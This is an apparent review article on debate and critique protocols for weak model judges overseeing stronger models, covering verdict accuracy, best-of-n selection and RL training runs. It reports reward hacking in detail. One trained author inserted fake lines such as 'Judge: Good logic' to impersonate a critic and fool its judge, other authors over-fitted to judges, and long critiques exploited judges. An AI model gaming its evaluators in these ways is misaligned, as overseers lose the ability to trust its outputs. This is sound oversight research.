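The May paper mainly compares full debate with open consultancy, where the judge reads the answer and its author's defence. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points with Gemini, 16 with Opus and 14 with the larger Qwen pair, though the Qwen gain fell to 7 with a simpler judge prompt. The other two pairs showed no measurable change, but the tests could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

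For a critique chain, comparing the answer alone with the answer plus a critique is more useful. Adding the critique gained the same three pairs between 14 and 18.5 points. On maths, only the larger Qwen pair gained clearly, by 7 points. *When does debate help a weak judge?* counts the gpt-oss maths pair as a success because debate beat consultancy by 0.746 to 0.682. But that judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The answer's author had made the judge's verdicts worse by defending it, and adding a critic only made up for this.

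Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. Wrong acceptances fell from 16.0% of all cases under consultancy to 8.7% under debate with the larger Qwen pair on code, from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. Wrong rejections hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances do more harm in training because they reinforce flawed reasoning, whereas wrong rejections only withhold a reward.

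One of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The model's code treated the request as impossible only if s was less than n. When the judge saw the code alone, it traced the examples from the problem statement, found they worked and accepted the code. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1. The judge then made its own test with n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the code built a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected the code.

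A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judge were guessing in both conditions, because consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts. The researchers replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, judges guessing at the observed acceptance rates would score 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, a difference of about 1 point compared with the 14 they measured. Accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for this pair and by nearly 11 for each of the two logic pairs. The gains therefore seem real, though somewhat smaller when measured by accuracy.

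### What the critic and the judge have to do

Elasky and colleagues based the two conditions described earlier, a better critic and a judge that checks the critique, on two measurements.

One test for a better critic compared the critic's score for agreeing or disagreeing with each answer with the judge's score when it saw only the answer. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairs that gained, slightly behind in the gpt-oss code pair, and only 0.7 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pair. A more obvious measure, how much better the stronger model is at checking answers than at producing them, didn't predict the result. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairs.

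In the pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer could therefore have skipped the judge and used the critic's decisions as labels, with about the same quality. That would be reasonable only because nobody had rewarded these critics for winning, since someone has to check a critic's attacks once it is rewarded more for attacking.

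To see whether judges checked the critique, the team had Claude Opus review the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own. In full debates, the judges in the three pairs that gained did some of their own work in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but only 31% after debate and 16% after a critique without rebuttals.

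In one case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed for n = 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, but the code had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker than these figures suggest. A single model did the reviewing, and no human checked its ratings. The June post also reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that checked every critique should depend less on the critic, although the questions that critics get wrong are probably also harder for judges. The team writes that the judges may mostly be rubber-stamping the critic's view, despite being told to verify the solution themselves.

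A stronger judge gains less from a critique. The team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the answers and critiques. When the judge saw only the answer, this raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801. When the judge also saw a critique, macro-F1 stayed at about 0.847, so the benefit shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6.

The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical and trace the code itself. Removing these instructions raised the smaller judge's score on the answer alone by 8.5 points. In one debate, both speakers correctly agreed that a program was right, but the judge rejected it for writing to the wrong place in a list, although the line just above prevented that. Removing the instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its replies were in a format the software couldn't read.

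### What the rebuttals changed

In the three pairs that gained, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged but made the process much more expensive. For the larger Qwen pair, judging an answer alone used about 21,000 tokens (chunks of text) per programming problem and cost 1.6 cents. Adding a critique raised this to 31,000 tokens and 2.1 cents, and adding rebuttals raised it to 60,000 tokens and 5.9 cents.

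The rebuttals changed more verdicts when the judge was the smallest model, Qwen3 4B. On code, they turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. Wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all cases, but wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The rebuttals made this judge more likely to side with the author but no better at telling when the author was right. In maths, its score fell by 5 points.

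The design also limited how much the rebuttals could help. A rebuttal is most useful when it exposes a false criticism, but these critics could agree with an answer, and they usually did when it was correct. They argued against about 1% to 5% of correct answers in four of the five pairs, and about 16% in the smaller Qwen pair. Neither speaker could change position during the exchange, so a critic that had agreed with a wrong answer couldn't use a counterexample it found later.

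A good rebuttal didn't always resolve a false criticism. In one case, a critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that lowers a counter. The author pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that one answer, one critique and one judgment is the best format for labeling an answer. They don't extend this conclusion to training, where rebuttals might help in ways that a single verdict can't show.

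### Selecting answers against a judge

Reward hacking usually develops during training, as a model adapts to its judge. Arcadia Alignment imitated this pressure without training a model. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6 35B, then scored each exchange by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if the answer was right.

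The researchers could now calculate what would happen if the author made n attempts and kept the one that scored best, a method called best-of-n selection. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, best-of-n picks it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% if the author picks at random. The same formula can be used to select the critic's most damaging critiques. The researchers first scored each answer against a critic that selects this way, then had the author select among the answers using those scores. This procedure is a small, sampled version of "there is an answer that survives every critique".

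The test used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

Without a critic, stronger selection made answers to the programming problems more convincing to the judge but less often correct. The author was over-fitting to the judge, which is the selection version of reward hacking. Selection did not cause over-fitting on the grid puzzles, where it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critique reduced the over-fitting on the programming problems and Lean proofs. The author won less often, and the answers it selected were more accurate.

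Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. As a control, the researchers gave the author extra thinking tokens to match the length of the longest exchange. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs. The researchers suggest that these proofs depend mainly on long, uninterrupted reasoning. A judge may also have trouble telling whether a Lean step works without running it, which would make it hard to recognise when a confident defence is wrong.

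On average, selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing over using an ordinary critique from a prompted model. Results on the ten programming problems suggest why. Selection helped on five, where some critiques found a numerical counterexample and others didn't, but it hurt on one where even the best critiques found none. With so few questions, the method can't detect small gains, so the result doesn't show that training a critic is useless.

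In Arcadia Alignment's example of a successful critique, the critic is right that a formula fails but gets the correct value wrong. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two end points, the author's formula gives 6. The critic said the right value was 4, and the judge's estimated probability that the answer was right fell to zero. The right value is 5. The first step reaches an end point, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average, because each attempt takes two steps and succeeds half the time.

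In a strict chain, a second-order critic who reported only that error would have let the wrong answer pass, as happened earlier with the prime formula.

A follow-up comment beneath the post distinguishes between averaging the judge's scores over many critiques of the same answer and picking the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, while picking helped very little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A chain that collects several independent critiques can therefore benefit from them without identifying the best one.

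### Training with and without a critic

In August, Kenton and colleagues published the training runs whose rules the first section described. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, which were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The author model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

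The table gives the author's best accuracy on held-out problems in each condition.

| What determined the author's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, which is only 2 points of accuracy. Avoiding a later decline in accuracy probably matters more. With a critic, the author's accuracy levelled off near its peak, whereas without one it fell even as the author's reward kept rising. On tasks with no known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't get worse with further training is safer.

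The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. During training, this correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations also shrank over time from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published solution shows how the author fooled the judge. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The author answered 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ possibilities. This answer assumes that letter 9 is always typed next. But the secretary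 may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters have been typed. If k older letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

This author had no opponent, yet its solution included the lines "Bob can't find flaws" and "Judge: Good logic", and the judge accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. A real critic could have pointed out the mistake about letter 9 in one sentence. With a critic in training, the author didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

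The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and includes only a single run with true answers. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised peak accuracy at 99.87%, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the author's solutions. Slower training could account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

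Two attempts to help the judge without a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, which led to faster reward hacking. The same could happen in chains like that of Wen and colleagues, where critics always compare two answers, if a developer trained the author on the result. In the other, the author had to write its solution in short numbered steps. The author's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, so making each step easier to check didn't help by itself.

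#### When a rebuttal helped

With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from letting the author reply to the critique. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, verdicts were most reliable when there was a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone and least reliable with neither. The author's accuracy followed the same order.

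With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced an author nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge produced with a critique alone. The weakened judge's verdicts were less accurate from the start, but they got worse at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for keeping the author accurate than how good the judge is at first.

#### Keeping the critic short

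These results depended on limiting the length of critiques. The author's accuracy collapsed in the runs mentioned earlier that had no word limit, so the researchers asked for critiques of at most 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. The limit applied only to text the judge and author could see, so the critic's private reasoning could be any length.

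Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic benefits from speaking second. This is partly intended, since it forces the author to be very convincing. But a critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error, and the judge might then miss it. They expect that a critic trained in this kind of debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

A word limit works well for flaws that can be shown briefly, such as the prime formula's failure at n = 40. A critique chain that rewards critics for convincing the judge would probably need a limit too, since they would have the same incentive to write at length.

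### Where the results agree and clash

All three teams found that one critique can help a weaker judge, but they measured different things. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the quality of verdicts on a fixed set of answers improved by 14 to 18.5 points, whereas in the training runs the accuracy of the author's new answers rose by 2 points. A critique that makes little difference to verdicts at the start of training might still be valuable later if it stops the author from learning to fool the judge. Tests of single verdicts can't show this effect, and Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments can show only its beginning.

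Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. These results fit the condition that the critic must know more than the judge, since judges such as GPT-5.2 were close to the debaters in ability. The comparison is loose, though, because those debaters had assigned sides.

The results on rebuttals are harder to reconcile, and the idea that rebuttals help only weak judges explains only some of them. The training runs support it, as does the fact that Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer in a single word. But Arcadia's conclusions hardly changed when that judge could reason first on the programming problems, and the smallest Qwen judge, which should have needed rebuttals most, didn't benefit from them.

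Much of the difference probably comes from how the critics behaved. Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede, and the trained critics stopped conceding because attacking earned more reward. In both cases nearly every right answer faced a false criticism, so rebuttals had something useful to correct. The critics that could agree made far fewer false criticisms. If this explanation is right, rebuttals help mostly by correcting the false criticisms that opposed rewards produce, and a chain whose critics are rewarded for accuracy needs rebuttals less. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same judge both kinds of critic, with and without rebuttals.

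With the smallest Qwen judge, and on the Lean proofs, the rebuttal made the judge side with the author more often, whether or not the author was right. A rebuttal helps only if the judge finds true defences more convincing than false ones. That may not happen if the judge is too weak or the task is too hard to check by reading.

The teams also disagree on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was about as good as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a fixed, untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic, and conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the author. Both could be true, because picking the best of ten or twenty answers puts far less pressure on a critic than thousands of training updates, which give the author time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's researchers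 suggest that a stronger critic might matter once the author has learned to get past the ordinary one.

The rebuttals in the selection and training experiments also gave the author the last word. In the four-turn training runs described earlier, the critic spoke last and learned to hold its criticism until then. It is therefore hard to tell whether a judge benefits from more turns or from hearing the author last.

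### The missing comparison

None of these experiments includes a second-order critic that had no part in writing the answer. When a rebuttal helped, it may have done so by exposing a false criticism, which an uninvolved critic could also have done. It may instead have helped because the author understood its own solution better than anyone else, or because the author spoke last.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could save a set of answers and first-order critiques, then spend the same number of tokens on each of the following:

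- a rebuttal by the author, which wants the answer to pass
- a second-order critique by a model that didn't write the answer and has instructions to say whether the first critique is sound
- another first-order critique, written without seeing the first
- more reasoning by the judge

The extra first-order critique is an important control because Arcadia Alignment found that averaging over several critiques helped a lot. Matching the number of tokens also matters. In the larger Qwen pair, the rebuttals used about 30,000 tokens per problem, roughly as many as three more critiques would have. Comparing a full set of rebuttals with one second-order critique would give the author an unfair advantage.

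The researcher would have to report separately how often the judge still believes a false criticism and how often it wrongly dismisses a sound one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rebuttals reduced one of these error rates and raised the other by about the same amount, which a single score would not show. The first-order critics should sometimes have to attack right answers, since otherwise there would be few false criticisms to catch.

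A version of the test that included training would be harder to make fair. The author's rebuttal can earn the same reward as its solution, which doesn't require known answers. A second-order critic rewarded for accuracy has to learn from problems with known answers, and if its developer then keeps it fixed while training the author, the author might learn what it misses. If the second-order critic were instead rewarded whenever the judge accepted its view, the reward would push it as much as the author to say whatever the judge finds convincing.
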